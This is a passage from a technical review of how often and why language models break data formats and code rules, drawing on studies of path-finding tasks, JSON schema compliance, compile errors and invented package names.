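| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The random-walk model had the most training data, which may account for some of its advantage. But the noisy-path model was no more robust than the shortest-path model, even though it had 14 times as much data and a much larger network. Variety in the training routes therefore seems to matter more than quantity. In Othello, too, the model trained on generated games played almost perfectly despite forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

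A detour follows the rules but puts the model in a situation that its training data rarely covered. A data record with fields in an unusual order or far more items than usual can do the same. A developer who tests a model only on typical records would miss this weakness, as the test of next turns did in Manhattan.

### When an early token depends on later ones

In the order record, the total comes after the quantity and the price, so the model can use both when it writes the total. Some formats put the calculated value first. An HTTP header, for instance, can state the length of the body that follows it, so the model has to work out that length before writing any of the body.

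In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a small task to isolate this difficulty. Several paths lead away from a start node, and the goal is the last node of one of them. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. Suppose one path runs from node 7 to 12 to 40, and another from 7 to 33 to 5. If the start is 7 and the goal is 5, the correct answer is 7, 33, 5. Only the choice of 33 is difficult, because the model has to trace the path back from the goal to find it.

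The models trained on 200,000 of these graphs until they reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than guessing, getting about 50% right with two paths and 20% with five. This happened with small and large transformers and with Mamba, a different architecture.

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to teacher forcing, the standard practice of training a model to predict each token from the true tokens before it. Once the model has seen the true second node, it can find every later node by looking up what follows the previous one in the list. This shortcut fails only for the second node, where the model must learn to trace the entire path backwards from just one token of feedback. A procedure that gets most of those steps right scores no better than a guess.

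Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers supplied a wrong second node, the models almost always followed the wrong path to its end. When the researchers reversed the training answers to run from goal to start, even models trained from scratch learned the task, so the original order alone had made it very hard to learn.

More recent work has found several ways around the problem:

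- *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) copies a later part of the path to an earlier place in the training text. Models trained this way can write their own subgoal first, and they solved graphs with paths of length ten.
- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds a second training task, to predict the order in which later tokens will appear. On graphs with five paths of length five, this was the only method tested that reached perfect accuracy. Predicting several future tokens at once failed there.
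- *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds that small transformers trained to predict two tokens ahead learn to reason backwards from the goal.

*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) calls the task an extreme case and notes that other transformer architectures can solve it. The 2024 result is therefore best read as showing that plain next-token training can fail on an easy task, not as a limit on current models. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them trace the path backwards first. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that written intermediate steps can make such tasks learnable.

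These experiments used only graphs, so the comparison with length headers is an inference. It is also imperfect, because a message body is much harder to predict than the rest of a path. If the prompt leaves the body open, the model can instead pick a length first and try to write a body that fits, but then it has to count accurately. Where a developer controls the format, the simplest fix is to move dependent fields to the end or have ordinary software fill them in.

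### Does every extra token add the same risk?

A popular argument holds that long outputs are bound to fail. If each token independently breaks the format with probability e, an output of T tokens is valid with probability (1 − e)^T:

| Risk per token (e) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

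By the same formula, the better chess model, with 99.8% legal moves, would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in 92% of games. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who cite versions of the argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others, give an example in which an error rate of 1% per token leads to an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens.

In their illustration, only one answer is right. A format accepts many, so only some unexpected tokens are errors. A partial output is a valid prefix if it can be continued into a valid output. Suppose a model omits the closing quotation mark of the product code and writes `"sku":"4006381333931,`. This is still a valid prefix of JSON, because the comma can belong to the string. But it is not a valid prefix under the order schema, which allows only digits in the code.

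An exact version of the formula needs no independence assumption. Let e₁ be the probability that the first token leaves no valid completion, e₂ the probability that the second does so if the first did not, and so on:

```
P(valid) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_T)
```

When the individual risks are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum. The multiplication in the popular argument is correct, but the argument relies on the assumption that every token adds the same amount to that sum.

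The experiments contradict this assumption. In the path task, nearly all the risk falls on one token, so a model facing five paths succeeds about 20% of the time whether the paths are short or long. In a chess study with GPT-2, *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020), illegal moves were rarest for pawns and much more common for bishops.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the errors were random. They reconstructed one street map from the random-walk model's routes and another from correct routes into which they had inserted random errors at the model's own error rate. The second map was much closer to the real Manhattan. The first had streets running in impossible directions, so the model's errors came from a faulty representation of the city.

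Length matters less when errors cluster at a few hard tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token record has ten hard tokens, each with a 1% risk of error, and the other tokens are safe. The record will be valid about 90% of the time, the same as if every token had a 0.01% risk. Adding a product description of 1,000 safe tokens leaves the rate at 90%, but the simple formula, which assumes equal risk at every token, predicts 82%. For a model like this, a developer should count the hard tokens, such as those where a string or bracket closes, and largely ignore the total length.

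Errors can also cluster in particular requests. If half of all requests have no risk of error and the other half have a risk of 0.002 per token, the average risk is 0.001 per token. At 1,000 tokens, the simple formula predicts that 37% of outputs will be valid, but 57% will be, because all of the easy requests succeed along with 14% of the hard ones. When risk varies between requests, a formula based on the average underestimates the share of long outputs that are valid.

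### One fatal token is enough

Strict formats nevertheless leave the least room for error when a system writes one token at a time. *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) points out that in ordinary prose, a wrong keyword does more damage than a wrong connecting word. A reader can often recover from either mistake, but a parser may be unable to.

The standard generation loop can't remove a token after generating it. In an essay, a model can write "that figure was wrong" and continue, but JSON has no way to mark a correction and doesn't even allow comments. A model that reasons before it answers can revise its draft, but the final record must still be free of errors that make it invalid.

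Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this kind of failure is partly superficial, because a model may have learned excellent next-token probabilities and still fail occasionally when it uses them to write. If so, software that detects an error, goes back and tries another token could recover a valid output. The failure on the path task is deeper because the model never learned the right probabilities for the decisive token.

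Critics of next-token training also worry about exposure bias. During training the model sees only correct text, but during use it continues its own output, which may contain errors that lead to more errors. Under strict validity rules, the first fatal error makes the whole output invalid, so later errors make no difference. Exposure bias therefore matters only if the model drifts into a valid but unfamiliar prefix and makes its first fatal error there. The Manhattan detours show that this can happen. Replacing 1% of turns with other legal ones reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

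Recovery from errors matters when the prompt itself is damaged, for example when a user asks a model to finish a broken file. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by giving each digit of an opening a 15% chance of being replaced at random. Models trained only on valid strings wrote a continuation that fitted the original opening about 30% of the time. Models also trained on strings with errors did so 60% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error.

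That improvement required a low temperature. With ordinary sampling, the models trained on errors always continued a damaged opening with more mistakes, and mostly continued a correct one correctly. They had learned to match the quality of the preceding text, which is what next-token training rewards.

### What theory predicts about length

The simple formula takes the risk per token as given, but training determines it. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how a trained model's total error changes with the length of its outputs. The answer depends on whether the models that training can choose from include the true source of the data.

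If it does, next-token training with the cross-entropy loss can avoid any growth of error with length. For a finite family of M models and n training documents, the following bound, originally by Foster and colleagues, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

```
D² ≤ 2 · log(100·M) / n
```

D is the Hellinger distance between the trained model and the source, which measures how much their distributions over whole documents differ. If every training document is valid, the probability that the model produces an invalid document is at most D, and this bound doesn't depend on document length. With 2^1000 candidate models, about 14 million documents are enough to guarantee 99% validity, whether each document has 100 tokens or 10,000. A model trained successfully on the longer documents must therefore have a much lower risk of error per token.

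The bound is too loose to certify a real network. If every setting of 86 million 16-bit parameters counts as a separate model, the same guarantee requires about 19 trillion documents. The useful result is that long outputs don't have to be less reliable than short ones.

Rohatgi and colleagues show, however, that if no model in the family matches the source, the squared distance can grow in proportion to the length, even when the family contains a model that would stay close to the source at any length. Next-token training may fail to select that model. Changing the per-token loss can't remove this growth, because any objective that sums separate losses for each token has the same limit.

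A different method could avoid the growth in principle, but it is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of language models, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth, under a standard cryptographic assumption. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, extra computation can reduce the growth by any chosen constant factor.

The n-gram model of LaTeX formulas clearly belongs to a family that doesn't match its source, because it can't condition on a brace that opened too far back. A transformer can attend to every open bracket in its input, so the favourable case probably fits JSON's punctuation better. The unfavourable case is more likely when a rule requires a value that the network can't compute before writing the next token, such as a checksum at the start of a long file.

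## How often do current models break a data format they were asked to follow?

The models in the grammar and board-game experiments each learned a single set of rules. Commercial models have seen many formats in training and can be given a new schema with almost every request. Researchers usually measure how reliably they follow a format in the prompt-only setting, in which the prompt describes the format, nothing enforces it during generation, and a validator checks the finished output. Developers have trained these models further after pretraining, so the failure rates are only indirect evidence about next-token training.

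### Nine models and one demanding schema

In August 2026, Verma tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a three-step task. The model first listed the people, places and other entities in a question and gave each an identifier. It then wrote down facts about them, and finally answered the question and rated its confidence. Some questions required facts from several Wikipedia passages, and others were about companies' financial reports.

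Each step had its own schema. An identifier had to be 3 to 31 characters long, start with a lower-case letter and contain only lower-case letters, digits and underscores. A fact or an answer could have at most 400 characters, and a note on how well the facts covered the question at most 250. Some fields had to agree with each other. For example, the entity count had to match the number of entities listed. The prompt contained the schema and an instruction to return only JSON, without code fences or explanation. A program then validated the output, and after a rejection the model had up to three more tries.

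Counting every try separately, the models made 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 (28.2%) failed. A program with fixed rules gave each failure one label:

| Failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A code fence before the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| A text or list outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| An identifier that breaks its pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema itself in place of a record | 38 | 3.4% |
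| Ordinary prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| A value that is not on the allowed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Any other parse error | 1 | 0.1% |

The single case in the last row was an empty output from a model that had apparently used up its token allowance before it wrote any text. Verma also removed the fences from the 681 fenced outputs and found no JSON syntax errors in them either, such as a misplaced comma, bracket or quotation mark.

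The overall rate hides large differences between models. These are the results under the main schema:

| Model | Attempts | Failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | Code fence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | Code fence |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | Schema in place of a record |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | Length |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | Identifier pattern |
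| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | Identifier pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | Length |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | Identifier pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | Identifier pattern |

Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the overall failure rate drops to 9.3%. It also made the most attempts, partly because every failure leads to another try. Counting only first tries avoids that distortion. Across all models, 75.7% of first tries were valid, but none of Haiku's 475 were.

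Even the lowest failure rate in the table matters in a pipeline. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9 times over 82 questions, so up to one question in nine needed a retry at some point.

Models with similar failure rates can fail for different reasons. GPT-4o mini, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o all failed in 14% to 16% of attempts, but each had a different main error. GPT-4o often returned the schema, or something structured like one, instead of filling it in. The prompt contained the schema, so more text of the same kind may have been a plausible continuation. None of the GPT-5.6 models made this mistake. Failure rates also depend on the task. Opus 4.8 failed in 1.2% of attempts on the Wikipedia questions and 10.9% on the financial ones.

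### What the code fences hid

A code fence is a line of three backticks before and after a block of code, used in Markdown, the markup that chat programs use to format text. Fenced JSON is common in chat answers and programming tutorials, so a fence is a plausible way to start a JSON answer. All 475 of Haiku's first tries began with one, although the prompt forbade fences.

Removing the fence, which software can do easily, made only 327 of the 681 fenced outputs (48.0%) valid. The other 354 broke another rule, nearly always a length limit. Removing it was enough for 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced outputs and 290 of Haiku's 640.

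A strict parser stops at the first backtick, so its error message doesn't mention over-long text further down. This can mislead a developer who is comparing prompts. Verma tried a prompt on Haiku that included one correctly formatted answer and one with a forbidden fence. Fences fell from 49.0% of attempts to 25.0%, while reported length errors rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. Removing the fences had mostly exposed length errors that were already there. When Verma also counted the length errors behind fences, the total was 37.8% with the old prompt and 36.9% with the new one. Verma treats this comparison as exploratory because the two prompts did not run on matching sets of questions.

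### Length limits and awkward names

Length limits are difficult for language models because the limits are set in characters, while the models write in tokens, which can contain one character or many. Models have a similar problem counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. The models missed the limits by small amounts. For example, Sonnet 4.6's over-long answers had 417 to 500 characters, against a limit of 400.

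Verma revalidated all 178 of Sonnet 4.6's stored outputs against a schema with higher length limits. All 18 outputs that had failed on length now passed, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. Almost two thirds of this model's failures therefore came from limits set slightly below the length it tended to write.

People can also miss such errors. Verma labelled 100 failures by hand, without seeing the program's labels, and disagreed with the program on 31. In 18 of those cases, the validator had reported that a field was too long, but Verma could not confirm this by reading the output.

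The street address that became `888_7th_avenue` broke the identifier pattern because it started with a digit. Four identifiers failed this way under the original pattern. Verma reran GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with a looser pattern that allowed a leading digit, and these failures disappeared. Identifiers longer than 31 characters still failed, with 4 cases before the change and 10 after. These counts are too small to estimate rates, but they show that a pattern causes failures where the obvious way to write a name breaks it.

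None of the 2,875 attempts that reached the checks for agreement between fields failed them, a better result than the difficulty of counting might suggest. However, the lists had at most eight items, and outputs that broke an earlier rule never reached these checks. Four attempts failed a different late check, on the form of the identifiers cited to support an answer. This was the only rule that Verma's prompt had left out.

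### Valid records with wrong values

Verma did not check whether the contents were true. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) scored form and content separately for 21 models. Each task combined a source, a question and a JSON schema. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 PDF documents and 115 meeting transcripts. The models received them all as text, so the results do not depend on how well a model reads images or understands speech.

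An output complied with the schema if it parsed and passed validation. Value accuracy was the share of field values that exactly matched an answer key, and an output that broke the schema scored zero. Both scores give more weight to complex schemas. For each source, the table shows the model with the best value accuracy alongside GPT-5.4, which had the highest compliance on the Wikipedia passages.

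| Source | Best model on values | Its value accuracy | Its schema compliance | GPT-5.4's value accuracy | GPT-5.4's schema compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% | 82.5% | 99.97% |
| PDF documents | Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% | 99.5% | 54.6% | 92.0% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% | 18.0% | 86.9% |

On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 almost never broke the schema, yet only 48.6% of its records matched the answer key in every field. Six of the 21 models had no parse errors in 5,000 records, and 19 had them in fewer than 2%. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, had the highest rate, at 13.2%.

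Errors in the values can be hard to notice. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded the target age as "25 to 35". The value has the right type and a believable range, so only comparing it with the transcript would reveal the mistake.

The strict scoring makes the models look less accurate than they are. "United States" scores zero if the answer key has "American", and so do correct list items in a different order. One of the published example schemas requires a free-text field for reasoning, where a good answer would rarely match the answer key word for word. The true share of acceptable values is probably above 83.0%, though by an unknown amount.

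Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, ranked sixth overall. All 21 models show a gap between compliance and value accuracy, so that finding does not depend on Interfaze-Beta.

In a small additional test on the 115 transcripts, the researchers also passed the schema to the provider to enforce during generation for three models. Compliance rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Changes in value accuracy ranged from −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Full enforcement should prevent invalid records unless the output reaches the token limit before it is complete. The limit in this test was 2,048 tokens, which may explain some of the remaining failures. Providers may also enforce only part of a schema.

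### The same model with an easier schema

Failure rates can also be close to zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani (2026) used three models to judge whether 250 security warnings about published research code pointed to real risks. For each warning, the model returned a JSON record with a label from a short list and several free-text explanations. If the record failed validation, the software requested a repair.

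When the models received all the relevant code in one prompt, GPT-5.6 needed no repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 needed one, and GLM-5.2 needed seven. Sonnet 5 also produced no valid record for two warnings, even after repair attempts. Its repaired and failed records together covered 3 of 250 warnings, or 1.2%, compared with its failure rate of 21.4% under Verma's schemas.

The comparison is rough, because the prompts and tasks differed and any enforcement by the provider would also have reduced the number of repairs. But the schemas probably account for much of the difference. A free-text explanation field can hold almost any string, so a record made up mostly of such fields gives the model few rules to break.

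### Formats that models know less well

JSON is common in the text that models learn from. *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Moscato and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unfamiliar format, a new notation called TOON that expresses the same data as JSON in about a quarter fewer tokens. Because the models had no built-in knowledge of TOON, the prompt included its rules. Eight open-weight models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, carried out 50 tasks in each of three established formats and the same tasks in TOON.

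| Established format | Outputs that parsed | Same tasks in TOON |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 99.0% | 63.0% |
| XML, which marks data with opening and closing tags | 98.5% | 62.2% |
| YAML, a format common in configuration files | 98.5% | 63.5% |

Results depended strongly on the model, which the averages don't show. On a score that combines parsing with the presence of required fields, Gemma 3 4B dropped from 0.78 in JSON to 0.05 in TOON. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.81 in JSON and 0.82 in TOON, so it could apply TOON's rules from the prompt alone. Outputs that parsed could also have the wrong structure. XML outputs averaged only 0.46 for required fields, compared with 0.80 for JSON.

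Some open-weight models often break even familiar formats. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that six such models, answering reasoning questions without format enforcement, produced valid JSON 65.0% of the time and valid XML 60.7% of the time. The best of them, Qwen3 8B, averaged 77.6% across four formats. Model size alone can't explain the gap between the two studies, because Masciari and colleagues also included models with 4 billion parameters. The tasks may explain part of it, since the models in *The Format Tax* had to solve a problem and format the answer in one output, with their separate reasoning mode switched off.

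Even strong models have trouble with specialised XML formats. An Information Delivery Specification is an XML file that lists what a digital model of a building must contain, such as a fire rating of EI30, EI60 or EI90 for every wall. *Ishigaki-IDS-Bench* (Kanazawa, Hidaka and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on writing these files from 166 sets of requirements, without enforcing the format or repairing the output. The industry's own audit tool checked each file at three levels. A score from 0 to 100 measured how closely the conditions in each file matched an expert's version, with penalties for missing and superfluous conditions.

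| Model | Tool can process the file | File passes the XML schema | File passes the standard and its vocabulary | Match with the expert's file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.4% | 45.8% | 33.1% | 42.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 30.1% | 27.7% | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0% | 37.3% | 25.9% | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.4% | 41.0% | 22.3% | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.0% | 19.3% | 16.3% | 40.0 |

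Nearly all the files resembled specifications closely enough for the tool to process them, but fewer than half passed the schema. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the most valid files, but GPT-5.5 came much closer to what the experts had meant. A developer who chose between them by validity alone would have picked the model with less accurate content.

GPT-5.5's results also depended heavily on whether the conversation contained earlier drafts of the file. In the 44 tasks that had drafts, 79.5% of the model's files passed the strictest level, compared with 9.0% in the 122 tasks that didn't. Revising may be easier than writing from scratch for several reasons, including that a draft contains unfamiliar structure and vocabulary that the model can copy.

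Small models can fail almost completely on such formats. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on BPMN, an XML format for diagrams of business processes. Six averaged fewer than 30 valid files in 105 tasks, and one model with 1.5 billion parameters produced none.

### Errors that follow other conventions

In health records, models often broke the rules by writing as doctors do. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) gave 320 invented patient cases to each of three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt included the schema and two correct examples. Of the 960 records the models produced, 89.0% were valid, with rates for individual models ranging from 85.9% to 91.6%.

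In 102 of the 106 invalid records, the first error found was a value outside its allowed list or a code in the wrong form. None of the 106 lacked a required field. For example, the schema required `BID` for a drug taken twice a day, but models wrote `BD`, which means the same thing and is common outside the United States. They also wrote `CPT_74140` for a billing code that had to be `74140`. Shen attributes these errors to medical texts in the training data, which follow clinical conventions more often than record-system conventions. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits the errors.

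Shen's schema also shows how a validity rule can lead to false records. It accepted a record only if two fields indicated that someone had checked for allergies and for drug interactions. A model could satisfy the rule by writing `true` in both fields, whether or not anyone had checked.

Some rules require facts the model can't work out. Bansal, Jindal and Wang (2026), in *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap*, had three Claude models convert 153 bills from two US state legislatures into a publisher's XML format. Every reference to an existing law needed that law's official identifier, which comes from an outside database. Without tools, the strongest model scored 0.806 out of 1 overall but only 0.232 on the identifiers. This is a real business example of the catalogue test in the order record. An invented identifier can have the right form and still lead a lawyer to the wrong statute.

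### How the results bear on the argument

If next-token training rewards resemblance to past text, models should make few errors where almost all past text follows the rule, and more where the usual way of writing something breaks it. The measurements broadly fit this prediction. In strong models, JSON syntax errors have become rare, but code fences, clinical abbreviations and faithful renderings of awkward names, which all look normal in other settings, still cause failures. The comparison with TOON is more direct evidence, because only the format changed while the models and tasks stayed the same. Llama 3.3 70B did not do worse in TOON than in JSON, which suggests that TOON is not simply harder to write.

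Strong models can apply a rule that they have met only in the prompt, so resemblance to past text can't be the whole explanation. Verma's exact combination of fields and limits was almost certainly absent from the training data, yet GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied it in 96.5% of attempts. Models may have learned to do this in pretraining, which includes many specifications followed by examples, or in later training. Failure rates for finished models can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

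## What kinds of rules do models break when they write code?

A JSON validator needs only the record and its schema, but whether a line of code is valid can depend on a declaration 300 lines earlier, a third-party library, or the contents of a public registry that day. If models make mistakes mainly where the surrounding text doesn't determine the answer, they should rarely break rules that depend only on nearby text and often break those that depend on distant code or outside information.

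### Six rules, from the nearest to the furthest

| Rule | What settles it | Does nearby text give the answer away? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax: brackets, operators and keywords are in order | The language's grammar | Nearly always, because the open brackets are already in the text |
| Names: every variable and function has a declaration | The rest of the file or project | Yes, if the declaration is in the model's input |
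| Types: each operation gets a kind of value it accepts | The declarations, plus some inference | Partly, because a value's type often appears nowhere in the text |
| Library interface: the function exists and takes these arguments | The installed version of the library | Only if its code or documentation is in the input |
| Package: the library itself exists | A public registry on that day | No |
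| Behaviour: the program does what the user asked | The user's intention, which tests cover in part | Only as far as the request spells it out |

In languages such as TypeScript, Java and Rust, a compiler checks the first four rules before the program runs. Python checks syntax in advance, but most other errors appear only when the faulty line runs.

The example from Mündler and colleagues in which CodeLlama misused `parseInt` shows how close together these rules can lie. The unfinished program is:

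```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

Continuing with `;` breaks the syntax because a bracket is still open. Continuing with `ber` produces `number`, and the program has no variable of that name. Continuing with `()` calls a number as if it were a function, which is a type error. CodeLlama continued with `, 10)`, which is also a type error because `parseInt` requires text, but nothing in the three lines above shows that requirement. Continuing with `.toString()` can lead to a program that compiles.

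### Type errors outnumber syntax errors

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on writing, translating and repairing short TypeScript functions. On average, 94% of the compile errors came from failed type checks and 6% from syntax. Undeclared names count as type errors here, because a grammar accepts a name whether or not it has been declared.

These figures are shares of the errors, and most of the programs compiled. On one set of problems, each model tried 636 times to write a function from a description. Gemma 2 2B produced 103 programs that did not compile, the 9B version produced 45, and the 27B version produced 15. Qwen2.5 32B produced 17, none of which failed because of syntax errors.

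Some of the code that caused type errors would have been valid in another language. While translating a Python function, Gemma 2 2B called `split()` with no argument, which Python allows and TypeScript does not. Other type errors came from rules that apply only in unusual cases. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a correct loop to find a number's largest divisor, but its function returned nothing if the loop ended without finding one. TypeScript requires a return value on every path.

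In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied a much larger collection of failures in four other programming languages. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and the open-weight GPT-oss 120B, wrote solutions to programming-contest problems, and a language model sorted the compile errors by cause. Its labels exactly matched those of human experts for 84% to 91% of a test sample, depending on the programming language.

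| Share of compile errors | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 56.6% | 35.5% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Incompatible types | 20.3% | 21.9% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Undeclared function | 6.8% | 16.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Rust's ownership rules for memory | – | – | – | 16.7% |

The study's list of causes has no separate entry for syntax errors, so we can't use it to confirm the 6% figure for syntax. It does show how much the mix of causes depends on the language's rules. C and C++ programs need an import line for nearly everything, even printing text, while Java's core library is available automatically.

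Imports may also be difficult because they come at the top of a file, so a model has to predict what the code below will use, much as it would have to predict a message's length to state it in a header. If so, some models have overcome the difficulty. Missing imports made up 532 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 compile errors in C++, but only 1 of GPT-oss 120B's 102.

### How often does code from 2026 models compile?

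The kinds of rules models break depend heavily on the size of the task. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and three older models on programs for industrial controllers, the computers that run factory machinery. Of 6,020 outcomes, 8.65% failed to compile or build, 12.39% ran but behaved wrongly, and 76.41% passed.

Whole projects are harder because every file has to be consistent with the others and with the build settings. In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to build 58 projects, each from a written description alone. A coding agent is a model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands. The two agents were Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running on GPT-5.4.

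| Language | Claude Code: builds | Claude Code: passes every test | Codex: builds | Codex: passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 92.3% | 7.7% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| Java | 81.8% | 36.4% | 72.7% | 36.4% |
| C++ | 72.7% | 18.2% | 54.5% | 18.2% |
| JavaScript | 63.6% | 36.4% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| Go | 58.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| All 58 projects | 74.1% | 22.4% | 63.8% | 20.7% |

Each language has only 11 to 13 projects, so the differences between languages are uncertain. Python's high build rate also means less than the other languages' rates, since a Python build checks few of the rules in the list above. The projects that built passed about 90% of their tests on average, but few passed every test.

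Newer models do far better on a similar task. *Zero2Repo* (2026) had agents build 17 projects from scratch and graded the results with tests the agents couldn't see. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex, passed every test for 15 projects and at least 96% for the other two. The smaller GPT-6 Sol, also in Codex, passed every test for 9 projects but only 30.1% for one of the others.

Models have made similar progress in translating code into Rust, which has an especially strict compiler. Mündler and colleagues cite a study in which about 25% of C-to-Rust translations by OpenAI's 2024 o1 models had compile errors. *Generative Compilation* (2026) reports that GPT 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 could solve about 80 of 100 C-to-Rust translation tasks, each covering an entire library, without compiler feedback. This comparison is only rough because the two sets of tasks differ.

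### Widely used and rare languages

All these languages are common in training data. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated the same programming problems into nine languages and gave them to four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The table shows the range of success rates on the hardest set, with one attempt per problem.

| Languages | Public GitHub repositories per language | Problems solved |
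|---|---|---|
| Python and Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59% to 89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27% to 84% |
| Gleam and MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0% to 1% |

Gleam and MoonBit are general-purpose languages whose stable versions appeared only in 2024, so the models had seen almost no code in them. Further pretraining on the little public code available raised the success rate to about 15%. The problems and the language rules stayed the same, so this increase supports the view that exposure matters.

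When a programming language is rare in models' training data, syntax becomes the main obstacle. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, tested GPT-5 and five other models on Cangjie, a language that Huawei's HarmonyOS has used since 2024. More than four fifths of the failed programs contained syntax from other languages, which the Cangjie compiler rejects. When the prompt included a Python solution to translate as well as a description, some models' code compiled less often than with the description alone. In those cases, the Python solution led the models towards Python conventions.

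Cheng and colleagues also added a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's syntax to the prompt. Of the methods that changed only the prompt, this gave the most improvement for the resources it used. As with the unfamiliar data format TOON, a model can apply rules that it reads in the prompt, although the results vary by model.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested models on deliberately strange programming languages. In Brainfuck, which has 2,028 GitHub repositories, 15% to 20% of attempts failed to compile, and logic errors were more common. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, which have 11 to 125 repositories each, 70% to 100% of attempts failed before they could run. Repository counts only roughly predict these failure rates, however. Befunge-98 has 86 repositories, fewer than Whitespace, but its results resembled Brainfuck's. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks,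 which may be hard for a model to write regardless of its training.

### Packages that don't exist

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They download packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models refer to packages that don't exist. In April 2026, five models each answered about 40,000 programming questions, half for Python and half for JavaScript, producing 199,840 outputs. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest.

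A program extracted the package names from install commands and import statements. In November, Churilov looked up each name in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if every lookup failed, or if somebody created the package only after the model wrote its name.

| Model | Invented, of all package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Outputs with an invented name |
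|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4 mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

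The invented package names look ordinary. In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto` and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Only the second package exists, but a reader couldn't tell that from the names.

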